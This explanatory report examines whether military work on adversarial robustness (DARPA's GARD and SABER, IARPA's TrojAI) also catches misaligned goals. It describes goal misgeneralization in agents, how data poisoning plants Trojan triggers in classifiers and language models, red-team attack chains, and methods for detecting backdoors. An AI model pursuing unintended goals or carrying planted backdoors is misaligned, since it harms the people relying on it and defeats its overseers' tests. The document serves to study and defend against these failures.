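# Whether military demand for adversarial robustness extends to detecting misaligned goals

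## Enemy attacks and misaligned goals as two kinds of failure

Adversarial robustness is an AI system's ability to keep working as intended while an enemy attacks it. A misaligned goal is one that a model pursues but its developers or operators did not intend. Either an attack or a misaligned goal can lead a military system to the wrong target, and an outside observer may not be able to tell which was the cause. But a misaligned goal can arise from ordinary training, with no enemy involved.

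Armed forces expect enemies to deceive and sabotage their AI, so they pay for tests against false sensor signals, decoys, poisoned data (training data that an attacker has tampered with) and backdoors (planted behaviour that stays hidden until a particular input triggers it). The question is whether that demand also leads them to look for goals that a model acquired in training without an enemy planting them. Most of the evidence is American. Much of it dates from 2025 and 2026 and concerns the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the executive branch has also called the Department of War since September 2025.

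The answer depends partly on how broadly "robustness" is defined. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts a system as robust if it behaves as intended across a broad range of circumstances, including unfamiliar and hostile inputs. By that definition, a model that pursues the wrong goal in an unfamiliar setting is not robust, so a buyer who asks for robustness is already asking about goals. Adversarial robustness is narrower. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), excludes flaws that cause failures when nobody is attacking. It lists "misaligned outputs", but as something an attacker causes.

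### Adversarial examples and the standard defence

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, often slightly, to make a model get it wrong. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which showed that a change too small for a person to notice could change an image classifier's answer. The altered images also tended to fool other networks, even ones trained on different data, so an attack that an enemy builds on a stand-in model may work on the real one. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a network that correctly labels a photograph of a panda but mislabels an altered copy that looks identical to the human eye.

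The attacks also work in the physical world. Vassilev and colleagues describe printed eyeglass frames that mislead face recognition, and black and white stickers that stop a classifier from reading a road sign.

Nobody can test against attacks in general, so testers begin with a threat model, a statement of who might attack, what they can reach and what they want. An attacker may control the training data, the model's parameters or only the inputs. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, while in a black-box attack, the attacker can do little more than send inputs and read the outputs. In red-teaming, a friendly team uses a threat model to attack the system and find its weaknesses before an enemy does. NIST's glossary defines red-teaming more broadly, as a structured search for flaws that can include unforeseen undesirable behaviour. A red team could therefore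 look for a misaligned goal, but whether it does depends a good deal on the threat model its employer provides.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote down the training objective that has become the usual starting point for defence. In slightly simplified notation it is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

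Here x is an input, such as a photograph, and y is its correct label. D is the distribution that these pairs come from, and E averages the bracketed expression over them. The model is f, and θ stands for its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The attacker's change to the input is δ, and ε is the largest size allowed for that change. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse.

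In the inner part of the formula, the attacker picks the permitted change to each photograph that does the most damage. In the outer part, training looks for the parameters that minimize the average loss over those worst cases. Mądry and colleagues carried out the inner step by repeatedly changing the image slightly in the direction that raised the loss, and bringing it back within the limit whenever it went past. They then trained the network on the altered image with the original, correct label. Against the strongest attacks in their tests, their best network for handwritten digits got more than 89% right, and their network for small colour photographs got 46%.

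The formula rests on three assumptions. First, there is a known right answer y, and it stays right after the change, because an altered image of a panda still shows a panda. Second, the change is limited. Third, the attacker is outside the model and can change only the input, while the defender chooses θ. When these assumptions hold, a loss close to zero for every permitted δ guarantees that no permitted attack will work. The guarantee covers only the permitted changes, which someone has to choose in advance.

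### Goals that nobody intended

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two ways in which a model can come to have the wrong goal. In goal misspecification, the training objective is wrong. The report's example is an experiment in which feedback from human evaluators rewarded persuasive answers, so models got better at convincing the evaluators that their answers were correct without being correct more often. In goal misgeneralization, the objective is right, but the model learns a different aim that happens to earn the same reward during training. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that one system can have both problems, when developers specify a goal imperfectly and the model then generalizes it badly.

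In the best-known demonstration of goal misgeneralization, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*) trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game. The character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was worth 10 points and everything else was worth nothing, so the reward matched what the researchers wanted. In training, the coin was always at the far right, against a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles skillfully, but it had learned to go right, so it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

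An agent that runs to the right could also have been heading for the wall, so Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments before they could favour "move right" over "move to the wall". Correcting the behaviour was easier. When 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent did far better at going for the coin. But the team knew which feature to vary because they had built the misleading pattern into the training levels themselves. A developer who does not suspect that the coin's position matters has no particular reason to move it.

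*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines goal misgeneralization by behaviour alone. A model has misgeneralized its goal if, in a new setting, it has the capabilities for the intended task but does not carry it out, and behaves in a way that fits some other task. The definition doesn't require the model to have desires, or even an internal representation of the goal. An agent that gets stuck in a corner doesn't meet the definition, because it has lost its competence. The paper calls goal misgeneralization a kind of robustness failure, in the wide sense of "robustness".

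The distinction between lost competence and a wrong aim matters in practice because fixing one can make the other worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans ahead using a learned model of how the world responds to its actions. Improving a poor model helps, but if the agent is also pursuing the wrong goal, a better model lets it reach that goal more reliably.

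### One drone and four failures

In this invented case, a firm trains a drone in simulation to find enemy air-defence vehicles. The drone receives a camera image and a reading from a radio receiver, and it earns a reward of 1 each time it reaches one of the vehicles. In every training mission the vehicles have their radar switched on, and nothing else in the simulation emits a radar signal, so flying to the vehicle and flying to the radar signal earn the same reward. The drone passes its tests, goes to the front, and fails in one of four ways.

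| Failure | Who caused it | What they altered | Does the formula cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A printed patch hides a real vehicle | The enemy, in the field | The vehicle's appearance | Yes, if the limit on δ suits patches |
| A dummy vehicle draws the drone in | The enemy, in the field | The scene, by adding an object | Only if the developer permits changes that large |
| The drone ignores any vehicle with a certain painted mark | A hostile supplier, before delivery | The model's parameters | No |
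| The drone turns towards a friendly radar | Nobody | Nothing | No |

Mądry and colleagues wrote their formula for classifiers, so it applies to the part of the drone that decides whether an object is an enemy vehicle. The patch fits the formula best because there is a real vehicle, the right label is "vehicle", and an outsider has changed the picture. The developer still has to measure δ in a way that suits a patch. Mądry and colleagues let every pixel change by a little, while a patch changes a few pixels by a lot, and a network that resists one kind of change may still misclassify pictures altered by the other.

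With the dummy vehicle, the attacker is again outside the system and the right answer is again known (this is not an air-defence vehicle), but adding a plywood launcher to an empty field is not a small change to the picture. A developer can expand the set of permitted changes to include dummies, and the protection will then cover the dummies the developer thought of.

The painted mark is a trigger, and the behaviour it sets off is a Trojan, also called a backdoor. Here the attacker has altered the model itself. The formula applies when the defender chooses θ, but a buyer who receives a finished model did not choose it. A thorough search for damaging changes could find the mark if it were small enough to fall within the limit, but the supplier can choose one that exceeds it.

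In the remaining case, an allied unit switches on its radar and the drone flies to it competently, because it learned to go to radar signals. Here δ is zero, since no one has tampered with the data, the parameters or the scene. The formula averages the loss over the training missions, where it was as low as it could be, but none of those missions contained a friendly radar. The firm rewarded the drone for reaching enemy vehicles, so this is goal misgeneralization. If the firm had rewarded it for silencing radars in general, the same crash would count as misspecification. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) describes a similar scenario, also hypothetical, in which a surveillance drone ordered to track enemy movements starts following humanitarian aid convoys.

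It would be wrong to conclude that imagining an adversary is useless against a misaligned goal. What matters is what the imaginary adversary may change. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give it control over whole situations instead of small alterations to an input. Their measure is regret, the gap between the reward that a policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions) earns in a situation and the best reward that any policy could earn there. The adversary picks the situations with the largest regret, and training tries to shrink it:

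$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{\Lambda}\; G(\pi;\Lambda)$$

where π is the policy, Λ is the adversary's chosen mix of situations and G is the expected regret.

The drone example shows why this could help. If one training mission in a thousand contains a vehicle with its radar off, and a radar-seeking drone succeeds in all the others, its average reward is 0.999 out of a possible 1. Ordinary training that stops within 0.001 of the best score can leave such a drone unchanged. An adversary that looks for regret would choose the mission with the silent vehicle, where the drone earns 0 but could have earned 1, and keep choosing it until the drone learns to find the vehicle. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove general versions of both claims. In their experiments, existing regret-based training methods resisted goal misgeneralization better than the standard method did, though they sometimes failed too.

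The proof requires that the developer can run the revealing situations in training and that the reward is correct when they occur. Both conditions would matter a great deal to an armed force. The firm's original simulation had no silent vehicles or friendly radars, so an adversary confined to it could not have chosen a revealing situation until someone thought to add those vehicles and radars.

### Two theses and three questions

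Researchers often sort these failures by who intends harm. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) assigns unintended behaviour, including misaligned objectives, to safety, and deliberate attack to security. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, use a related test that separates the two less cleanly, because both involve an adversary. In what they call misuse, the adversary is the user, and in misalignment it is the AI system itself. They propose guarding against a misaligned model much as a computer-security team guards against an untrusted insider.

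There are two theses about whether military demand for protection against enemy attacks extends to detecting misaligned goals. The first is that a force that has to prepare for deception and sabotage will also come to test its models for goals that no enemy planted. The second is that such a force will buy protection against enemies, but any search for unplanted goals will need a sponsor and a reason of its own. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (Pistillo and Stix, 2025), a memorandum from the AI evaluation group Apollo Research, takes a position close to the first. It argues that the Pentagon's existing requirements for "reliable" and "governable" AI call for tests of whether a model hides misaligned goals.

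A programme, policy or law can be weighed as evidence between the theses by asking where the flaw is assumed to come from, what testers look for, and who, if anyone, is required to look.

A programme's assumption about where a fault comes from need not determine what it searches for. Pistillo and Stix point out that misalignment can be accidental or deliberate, and that an attacker could poison a model to make it misaligned. A programme that assumes a hostile supplier might therefore look for misaligned goals, or it might look only for triggers. In the drone's case, a team looking for a trigger would test whether any mark or pattern makes the drone ignore a vehicle. A team looking for a learned goal would switch off the vehicle's radar, put a friendly radar elsewhere, and watch where the drone went. If the enemy fits the dummy vehicle with a transmitter, however, a test against decoys could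 reveal by accident that the drone is drawn to radar.

A programme can easily skip an optional test when time or money is short. NIST's catalogue of attacks is voluntary guidance. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) goes further in substance, proposing that assessments of whether a military AI system is ready for use should include assurance that it will not pursue an unintended goal. The firm in the example could adopt that criterion now, but the proposal is not binding because it comes from a research paper.

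## DARPA's GARD and SABER programmes against enemy deception

The clearest case of military demand for adversarial robustness is a pair of programmes on how enemies can deceive AI, run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception) paid researchers to build defences. SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) pays contractors to attack the military's own vehicles and drones, under contracts that run into 2028.

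### GARD and the tools it left behind

DARPA (2019) justified GARD with the example of an altered stop sign that a self-driving car mistakes for a 45 mph speed limit sign. Defences at the time were designed against specific attacks. DARPA wanted GARD's researchers to build defences against broad categories of attack and to test them in scenarios, because the usual simple scores might be poor measures of security. This was ambitious, since the min-max objective protects only against the changes a developer has chosen to allow. Intel and the Georgia Institute of Technology led one of the teams, in what Intel described as a four-year, multimillion-dollar effort.

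GARD's most lasting product is probably its software. DARPA (2021) describes two of the programme's public tools. Armory is a testbed where researchers run a defence against known attacks, then change the scenario to see whether the result holds. It draws on the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a software library that covers four threats: evasion (using adversarial examples), poisoning, extraction (copying a model by querying it) and inference (working out what was in its training data). IBM had started ART before GARD, but Bruce Draper, then GARD's manager, says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA's New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks* that the programme "made it better".

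DefenseScoop (2024) reported from budget documents that DARPA planned to wind GARD down in the 2024 fiscal year. By March 2024, DARPA had given some of the tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which was founded in 2022 to help the department adopt AI faster. Matt Turek of DARPA told ClearanceJobs (2024) that the office could adapt them to military needs. *Adversarial AI Testing & Evaluation* describes one adaptation, HEART, which IBM built with the office's JATIC programme. HEART extends ART for uses such as drones and surveillance.

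So the demand continued after the research programme ended, which is some evidence that it is real. But all four of ART's threats involve an attacker, so a test office that adopts the library gets no test for misaligned goals that arise without one.

### What laboratory attacks leave unknown

Researchers have shown many times that an attacker can fool a model, but according to DARPA's *SABER*, most of those demonstrations took place in simulations or in physical settings far more controlled than a battlefield. DARPA therefore concludes that the operational risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown".

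DARPA described the problem in its solicitation, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, published on 12 March 2025. In most published work, the attacker already has the model's weights (its parameters) and controls its inputs exactly. A real enemy would first have to steal the weights or break into the system. A printed patch that fools a classifier in the laboratory would also have to work outdoors, where a moving camera sees it from changing distances and angles, perhaps through glare or rain. DARPA therefore treats the published results as an upper bound on what an attack can do, and wants to find out how close to that bound an enemy could get.

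The bound may be less certain than it sounds, because most of those experiments tested one kind of attack at a time. Nathaniel Bastian, the Army lieutenant colonel who manages SABER, says in DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) that nobody has fully explored how an enemy could combine methods to do real harm.

### The vehicle, the drone and the attacks

SABER tests a self-driving off-road vehicle and a rotary-wing drone for reconnaissance and strike missions. DARPA expects the vehicle to carry ordinary and thermal cameras, satellite positioning, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The drone will probably have only the cameras. Its developers are adding AI to let it finish its mission when jamming cuts off the human operator, so the AI takes over when nobody can correct it.

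DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) answers 99 questions from bidders. One bidder assumed that the SABER vehicle would come from RACER, a DARPA programme that developed driving software for any ground vehicle (DARPA, 2026), and asked whether defeating a single sensor would be enough. DARPA did not confirm the vehicle, but replied that the red team would have to consider several sensors.

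Both machines use discriminative AI, which interprets sensor data, as opposed to generative AI, which produces content such as text or images. Another bidder asked whether language models were in scope, and DARPA said no.

Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a slide presentation for bidders, marks eight points where an attacker could interfere, from the scenery that a sensor records to the link that feeds data to the finished model. The attacks fall into a few types:

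| Type of attack | Example from DARPA's plans |
|---|---|
| Physical | Print a glare-resistant patch and place it where the cameras will see it |
| Data poisoning | Break into the data store used for retraining and tamper with its contents |
| Model theft | Copy the model's weights, or probe the model to recreate its training data |
| Cyber | Change the weights or the sensor input so that the vehicle steers wrongly |
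| Electronic | Emit signals that subtly distort what the sensors register |

DARPA wants the red team to link these into what it calls an AI kill chain, a sequence of steps that ends with the AI failing. A team might break into a network to copy the weights, use the copy to design a patch, and leave the patch beside the vehicle's route.

The solicitation's example of data poisoning resembles the problem of misaligned goals. The attacker tampers with the training data so that the model does badly in one particular environment but still performs well on test ranges. The hypothetical drone that flies towards radar signals would also pass its tests and fail at the front, even without poisoning. Comparing a model's behaviour across many environments might catch either fault. But SABER pays contractors to create the poisoned model, and leaves the search for planted behaviour in a delivered model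 to other work, such as the TrojAI programme.

How much the red team knows will vary. In the solicitation, DARPA rules out giving it passwords, preinstalled backdoors or model weights in advance, so getting in is part of the attack. In its answers to bidders, DARPA promises to try white-box, gray-box, black-box and "hidden-box" access, the last apparently its name for what one bidder had called "no box". The two statements seem to conflict slightly, unless the team starts with nothing and DARPA releases information for particular experiments. Comparing the levels of access should help a commander judge how much protection secrecy gives.

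### The exercises and the score

DARPA has planned two exercises, the first with the ground vehicle and the second with the drone. Each lasts nine months and includes four experiments of about a week each, in months one, three, six and nine. In the first experiment, a government team attacks with existing tools to set a baseline. In the later experiments, the team uses what the contractors have developed. The teams that own the vehicle and drone provide them and support the experiments.

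The score is called AI red team effectiveness, or ARTE:

$$\text{ARTE} = \frac{1}{\theta_P P + \theta_T T + \theta_C C}$$

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one. Performance is average speed to a destination for the vehicle and the share of successful missions for the drone. T and C are the time and cost of producing and delivering the attack, each scaled between 0 and 1. The three θs are the weights on P, T and C, and they sum to one. An attack that does more damage, takes less time or costs less makes the denominator smaller and the score higher. DARPA expects the score to exceed the baseline by 10% in month three, 20% in month six and 40% in month nine.

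Suppose P counts for half, and T and C for a quarter each. The vehicle averages 20 km/h undisturbed and 12 km/h under attack, so P is 0.6. If T is 0.8 and C is 0.4, the denominator is 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6, and the score is about 1.67. Now suppose the red team learns to mount the same attack faster and more cheaply, so that T falls to 0.3 and C to 0.2, while the vehicle still averages 12 km/h. The denominator is now 0.425 and the score about 2.35, a rise of 41%. The team has met the final target, although its attack slows the vehicle no more than before.

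Rewarding that makes sense if the worry is an enemy with little time or money, but it means the score can rise without any new discovery about the vehicle. Bastian also uses the inverse of the score as a stand-in for operational risk, which needs careful reading because, by this formula, the inverse falls as attacks become more dangerous.

### Contracts and results so far

DARPA told bidders to plan for a start in early November 2025, but the contracts on public record came later. SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) lists an award of $3,888,370 to BAE Systems, dated 1 February 2026. DARPA is reimbursing BAE's costs instead of paying a fixed price, saying the research was too uncertain for anyone to estimate its cost. The contract database HigherGov (2026) records 51 bids for the BAE contract and an end date of 31 January 2028.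 Lockheed Martin won a contract worth up to $4,699,075 in the same month as BAE, according to HigherGov's *HR001126CE029*. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests.

These three contracts total about $12.6 million, which is small for defence procurement. Bidders seem to have shown much more interest than that sum would suggest. Bastian says in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that their response left him "blown away".

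When a bidder asked whether DARPA wanted defences as well as attacks from SABER, the agency answered that it wanted vulnerability assessments and was "not interested in defense". The owners of the vehicle and the drone will learn what the red team found, but making their systems more robust is outside the programme. The work therefore helps defence only indirectly, though the trade press has called it defensive, as in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026).

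If the 24-month schedule runs from BAE's start date, the vehicle exercise began in June 2026 and three of its four experiments were due by the end of November. The drone exercise would follow from March to November 2027. No results from either exercise appear to be public. Any results may stay unpublished, because much of the work is classified Secret and DARPA must approve anything the contractors want to publish. For now, SABER provides good evidence of what the Pentagon will pay to have attacked, but little evidence of how well those machines withstand attack.

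### Failures without an attacker

Neither the solicitation's tasks nor the answers to bidders cover behaviour that an attacker did not cause. This follows from DARPA's definitions, in which an "AI attack effect" is an impact "by an adversary's attack" that lets the adversary manipulate the system's output and so degrade or stop it. Contractors either develop ways to produce such effects or build the toolkit that combines them.

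The red team may alter the surroundings, the sensors, the data, the model or the software that runs it, as long as the AI is what fails. It may not take over the steering without affecting the AI, or attack the command network.

DARPA recognises that models also fail when no enemy attacks them. It notes that a great deal of research already deals with natural drops in performance when conditions in the field differ from those in the training data, and presents deliberate attack as the less explored problem. This is a fair reason to fund SABER, but a weaker reason to think that existing research covers misaligned goals, because a model can pursue the wrong aim without losing its skill, as the CoinRun agent did.

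DARPA mentions natural errors once in the solicitation, noting that an enemy could exploit them. SABER might therefore uncover a learned goal. A red team facing the radar-seeking drone would have good reason to discover its habit, since a cheap transmitter in an empty field would lure it away, and ARTE rewards cheap attacks. But the team would probably report the drone as vulnerable to decoy transmitters, and the developers might respond by teaching it to recognize decoys. After that fix, the drone could still fly to a friendly radar. The red team would also have no reason to look for a wrong aim that an enemy could not use.

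The scoring makes such an aim easy to miss. Suppose a drone completes every mission when nobody attacks it and half of them under attack, so P is 0.5. A second drone has a learned fault that spoils one mission in ten, whether or not it is attacked. It completes 90% of missions undisturbed and 45% under attack, so P is again 0.5. The fault lowers both rates by the same proportion and leaves P unchanged. The drone's owners may well want to know why it fails those missions, but the red team gets no credit for finding out.

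This is weaker evidence than it might seem against the idea that preparing for enemies leads to a search for misaligned goals. SABER tests small models that interpret sensor data, and it makes little sense to ask whether a model that labels terrain has a hidden goal. The vehicle's goal-directed behaviour comes mostly from the software that plans its route. An armed force could ignore learned goals here and still look for them in an agent built on a language model. A newer programme, the subject of DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), explicitly mentions misaligned goals. Still, SABER shows that a force can define a threat, write contracts and schedule 18 months of exercises around robustness without requiring anyone to look for a goal that no enemy put there.

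### Whether AI red-teaming has become too narrow

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar et al., 2025) argues that red-teaming has become too narrow. It began in the military as an exercise in critical thinking, in which a team questioned the assumptions behind a plan. In AI, the paper argues, it has largely become a search for flaws in individual models, which overlooks how models, users and their surroundings interact. The paper is mainly about generative AI, but it is worth asking whether its criticism also applies to SABER.

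Bastian complained to SIGNAL Media that testing had been "overly focused on the model", and SABER attacks the whole chain from the landscape to the finished system. DARPA also counts the effect on a human who supervises the machine. But it tells bidders to assume that the machines work independently and not as a swarm, so interactions between them get little attention.

SABER searches more parts of the system for failures, but it fixes in advance what counts as a failure and who causes it. A red team in the older sense might also look for failures that need no enemy. Given the drone that hunts air-defence vehicles, it might ask why every vehicle in training had its radar on, and what the drone had really learned to look for.

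A practical argument for the narrow scope is that it makes results measurable. With a defined attack, the red team can run the same vehicle over the same ground with and without the attack and attribute the difference to it. The team can then compare a patch with a jammer, or this year's tools with last year's. A team told to look for any misaligned goal the model might have cannot make such comparisons. If it finds nothing, it cannot easily tell whether the model is sound or the search was poor, and a contracting officer would struggle to set a numerical target for the work, such as a 40% improvement.

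This reply explains why a two-year programme with a small budget would leave goals out, and it seems right as a defence of SABER on its own terms, but it does not show that goals can't be measured. Langosco and colleagues moved the coin and counted how often the agent went for it. A test team could similarly fly the drone past a friendly radar a hundred times and count the wrong turns. The hard part is thinking to include a friendly radar in the test, and the older exercise was meant to help with that kind of problem.

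SABER's scope could influence military testing after the programme ends. DARPA intends to pass its methods to the Pentagon's office for operational testing and to US Cyber Command, among others. Bastian told bidders that no Pentagon organization yet had proper guidelines for certifying or using AI red teams. If those offices base their guidelines on SABER's toolkit, they will have a routine way to test for attacks but will need to look elsewhere for any test for learned goals.

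## TrojAI and the search for behaviour planted by an enemy

SABER leaves the search for planted behaviour to others. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, launched TrojAI (Trojans in Artificial Intelligence) in 2019 as a two-year effort to do this, and later extended it. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of 23 January 2026 by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, presents the results. IARPA is not part of the Pentagon, though several of the agencies it serves are. Of the security programmes, TrojAI comes closest to a search for hidden intent, because a Trojaned model passes its ordinary tests and still contains a second behaviour that an enemy can switch on.

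### How an enemy plants a Trojan

IARPA's web page *TrojAI* gives the example of a classifier that separates soldiers from civilians by whether they wear fatigues. An enemy with access to the training data could add a particular military patch to the uniforms in some photographs of soldiers and relabel those photographs "civilian". Training would lower the loss on these photographs as it does on the others, so the classifier would learn to label people in fatigues as soldiers unless they wear the patch. It would still do well on any test set without the patch, but the enemy's troops could wear the patch in the field to be classified as civilians.

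The trigger has to be something the enemy controls and that is otherwise rare, or the model's mistakes would expose it. TrojAI's evaluators made their triggers more selective by also putting them on correctly labelled images of other classes, so the model learned to react only to the right combination of trigger and class. Some triggers worked only in one position or colour, and others were filters over the whole picture, such as a sepia tint. One object detector found every zebra in a photograph except the one with a patch on it.

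IARPA had in mind a buyer who gets a finished model from a supplier, or downloads one, and cannot inspect the training data. So the programme assumed from the start that someone had planted the flaw deliberately. A detector received the model, sometimes with a few clean examples, and returned a probability that the model contained a Trojan.

### The rounds and the scoring

TrojAI ran as a series of contests. Evaluators from NIST and three other institutions built 19,264 models in 27 sets, and about half of the models had Trojans. The models classified images, detected objects, processed text, played simple games or recognized malicious software. Only 194 were large language models, and the largest of these had nine billion parameters.

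Four teams under contract built detectors, and outsiders could enter too. NIST released some models for practice and kept the rest sealed. Teams submitted their software, and NIST ran it on the sealed models without them present, so nobody could solve the cases by hand. Later rounds had fewer practice models, sometimes just one clean and one Trojaned.

The main metric became the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen Trojaned model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. A detector that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1.

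### Weight analysis

Weight analysis looks for a Trojan in a model's weights without running the model. One of the teams illustrated why this can work. In the last layer of a classifier, each possible answer has its own row of weights. If a trigger forces the answer "civilian" whatever else is in the picture, a much wider range of features has to lead to "civilian" than to the other answers, so its row tends to have an unusually large amount of positive weight.

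The more general method needs many models that do the same job, and an investigator who knows which of them have Trojans. She turns each model's parameters into one long list of numbers, T. Two networks can do the same thing with their internal units in a different order, so she may sort the numbers to make the lists comparable. She keeps the numbers that best separate the two groups (one team kept 1,000) and trains a simple classifier on them:

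$$P(\text{Trojan}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot T+b)}}$$

Here w holds one coefficient for each number in T, which sets how strongly that number counts for or against a Trojan, and b is a constant. Training chooses w and b to bring P close to 1 for the Trojaned models and close to 0 for the clean ones. Checking a new model then takes one quick calculation. For one set of small digit classifiers, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87.

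The method takes little compute, but it gives only the probability that a network contains a Trojan and does not identify the trigger. It also works less well when a large network is trained on an easy task, because the network has many spare parameters and a Trojan can go undetected among them.

### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion runs the model and works backwards to the trigger. Reese and colleagues count Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, among the founding defences of this type. For a suspected target answer t, its objective is in essence

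$$\min_{m,\,p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[L\big(f_\theta((1-m)\odot x+m\odot p),\,t\big)\Big]+\lambda\,\|m\|_1$$

As before, x is a clean image, f is the model and L is the loss. The pattern p holds the colours of a possible patch. The mask m has a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how far the pattern replaces that pixel. The symbol ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The first term is small when the model gives the answer t for the patched images. The second term adds up the mask to measure the size of the patch, and λ sets how heavily size counts.

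The search starts from a random patch and changes it step by step to lower the total, ending with the smallest patch it can find that makes the classifier label every image t. The investigator repeats this for every other possible answer. It should take a large patch to make a clean classifier label every soldier "civilian". If a tiny patch is enough, and every other answer needs a much larger one, the investigator has probably found a Trojan. *DISTIL* (Mirzaei, 2025) uses the trigger's strength instead of its size. It measures how far a reconstructed trigger shifts the model's probability from the true answer to the target, and reports a Trojan if the largest shift passes a threshold.

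Trigger inversion closely resembles the attack in Mądry and colleagues' training formula. That attack looks for a separate change to each picture that produces any wrong answer, while trigger inversion looks for a single change that produces the same answer on all of them.

Searching every answer is slow. Existing scanners took an average of 50 hours to check an object detector, but the contest allowed ten minutes. One of the teams built ODSCAN, which cut the time to a few hundred seconds by dropping unpromising candidates early.

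For language models, the same team searched for the planted response rather than its trigger. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a model that has learned a fixed malicious sentence tends to complete it once given the beginning. The team's method, BAIT, tries each token in the vocabulary as the first token and looks for a continuation that the model produces with unusually high probability across many harmless prompts.

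### How well the detectors did

The table gives AUCs for selected rounds. The middle column shows results for one team's standard version of the linear method above. The last column shows the best result that Reese and colleagues list under trigger inversion.

| Models | Linear weight analysis | Trigger inversion and related methods |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, June 2020 | – | 0.91 |
| Object detectors, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
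| Traffic-sign classifiers, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detectors, February 2023 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Game-playing agents, July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Game-playing agents, August 2023 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Network-traffic classifiers, February 2024 | – | 0.71 |
| Language models, April 2024 | – | 1.00 |

Weight analysis was excellent on some sets of models but no better than guessing on the object detectors of February 2023, which were trained on more varied data and had more varied triggers. Teams also put a lot of work into tuning their methods for each round, so a high score in one round is weak evidence of how well a method will do in the next.

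The perfect score on language models warrants the most caution, because the test set contained 12 models and the Trojans were fixed phrases with fixed responses. A model with the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" would complete the phrase when given the word "mercury". The evaluators later built subtler Trojans, including one where the model answers the question correctly and then shifts to advertising an invented product, with new wording each time. Reese and colleagues list no trigger-inversion result for the larger set of language models from October 2024.

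They also tried the detectors on 12 language models whose triggers worked less often than the 95% the contest had required. Four detectors with perfect scores on the original test gave very uneven results on these models, and the worst performed close to chance. This gap matters because an enemy whose model has thousands of users may not need a trigger that works every time. On older question-answering models, by contrast, weak triggers lowered the typical detector's AUC by less than 0.05.

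Removing a Trojan proved harder than detecting one. TrojAI scored each removal method by multiplying the share of the attack's success it eliminated by the share of the model's ordinary accuracy it preserved. The best methods scored above 0.9 on image classifiers, but only about 0.52 on language models. There has been progress since. In the Anti-BAD Challenge (2026), a backdoor-removal contest, the winners scored 91 out of 100 on a similar combined measure, though only 76 on their weakest task.

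Reese, who managed the programme, said in IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024) that planting Trojans was relatively easy and that detection got harder as models grew. In the final report, he and his colleagues call large language models a "security crisis". They recommend that organizations set up an AI red team or a certification body to test models before critical use, but the recommendation is not binding.

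### Agents that walk into lava

TrojAI's game-playing agents have something like a goal. In one game, an agent crosses a grid to reach a green square and must avoid squares of lava. The evaluators planted the Trojan through the reward, which the agent normally earned for reaching the green square but earned for entering lava when the trigger was present. The resulting agent had two aims, and the trigger switched it from one to the other. In a harder version, the trigger was a cross of five lava squares, a pattern that could turn up in the game by chance.

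The best-performing method here came from a team at SRI International, who took ordinary game positions and measured how small changes in what the agent observed would alter its choice of action and its estimate of future reward. The method didn't reconstruct the trigger. Clean agents had a strong aversion to moving towards nearby lava, which Trojaned agents lacked even when the trigger was absent. A classifier trained on such measurements reached an AUC of 0.99 in the first game and, without any adjustment, 0.98 in the harder one.

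This is the best evidence in TrojAI that a tool from a security programme could help find a misaligned goal, because the tool examines what the agent treats as good or bad and does not depend on the form of the trigger. But the researchers had two large advantages. They knew in advance that the agent should avoid lava, and they had hundreds of clean and Trojaned agents to learn from.

### "Natural" Trojans

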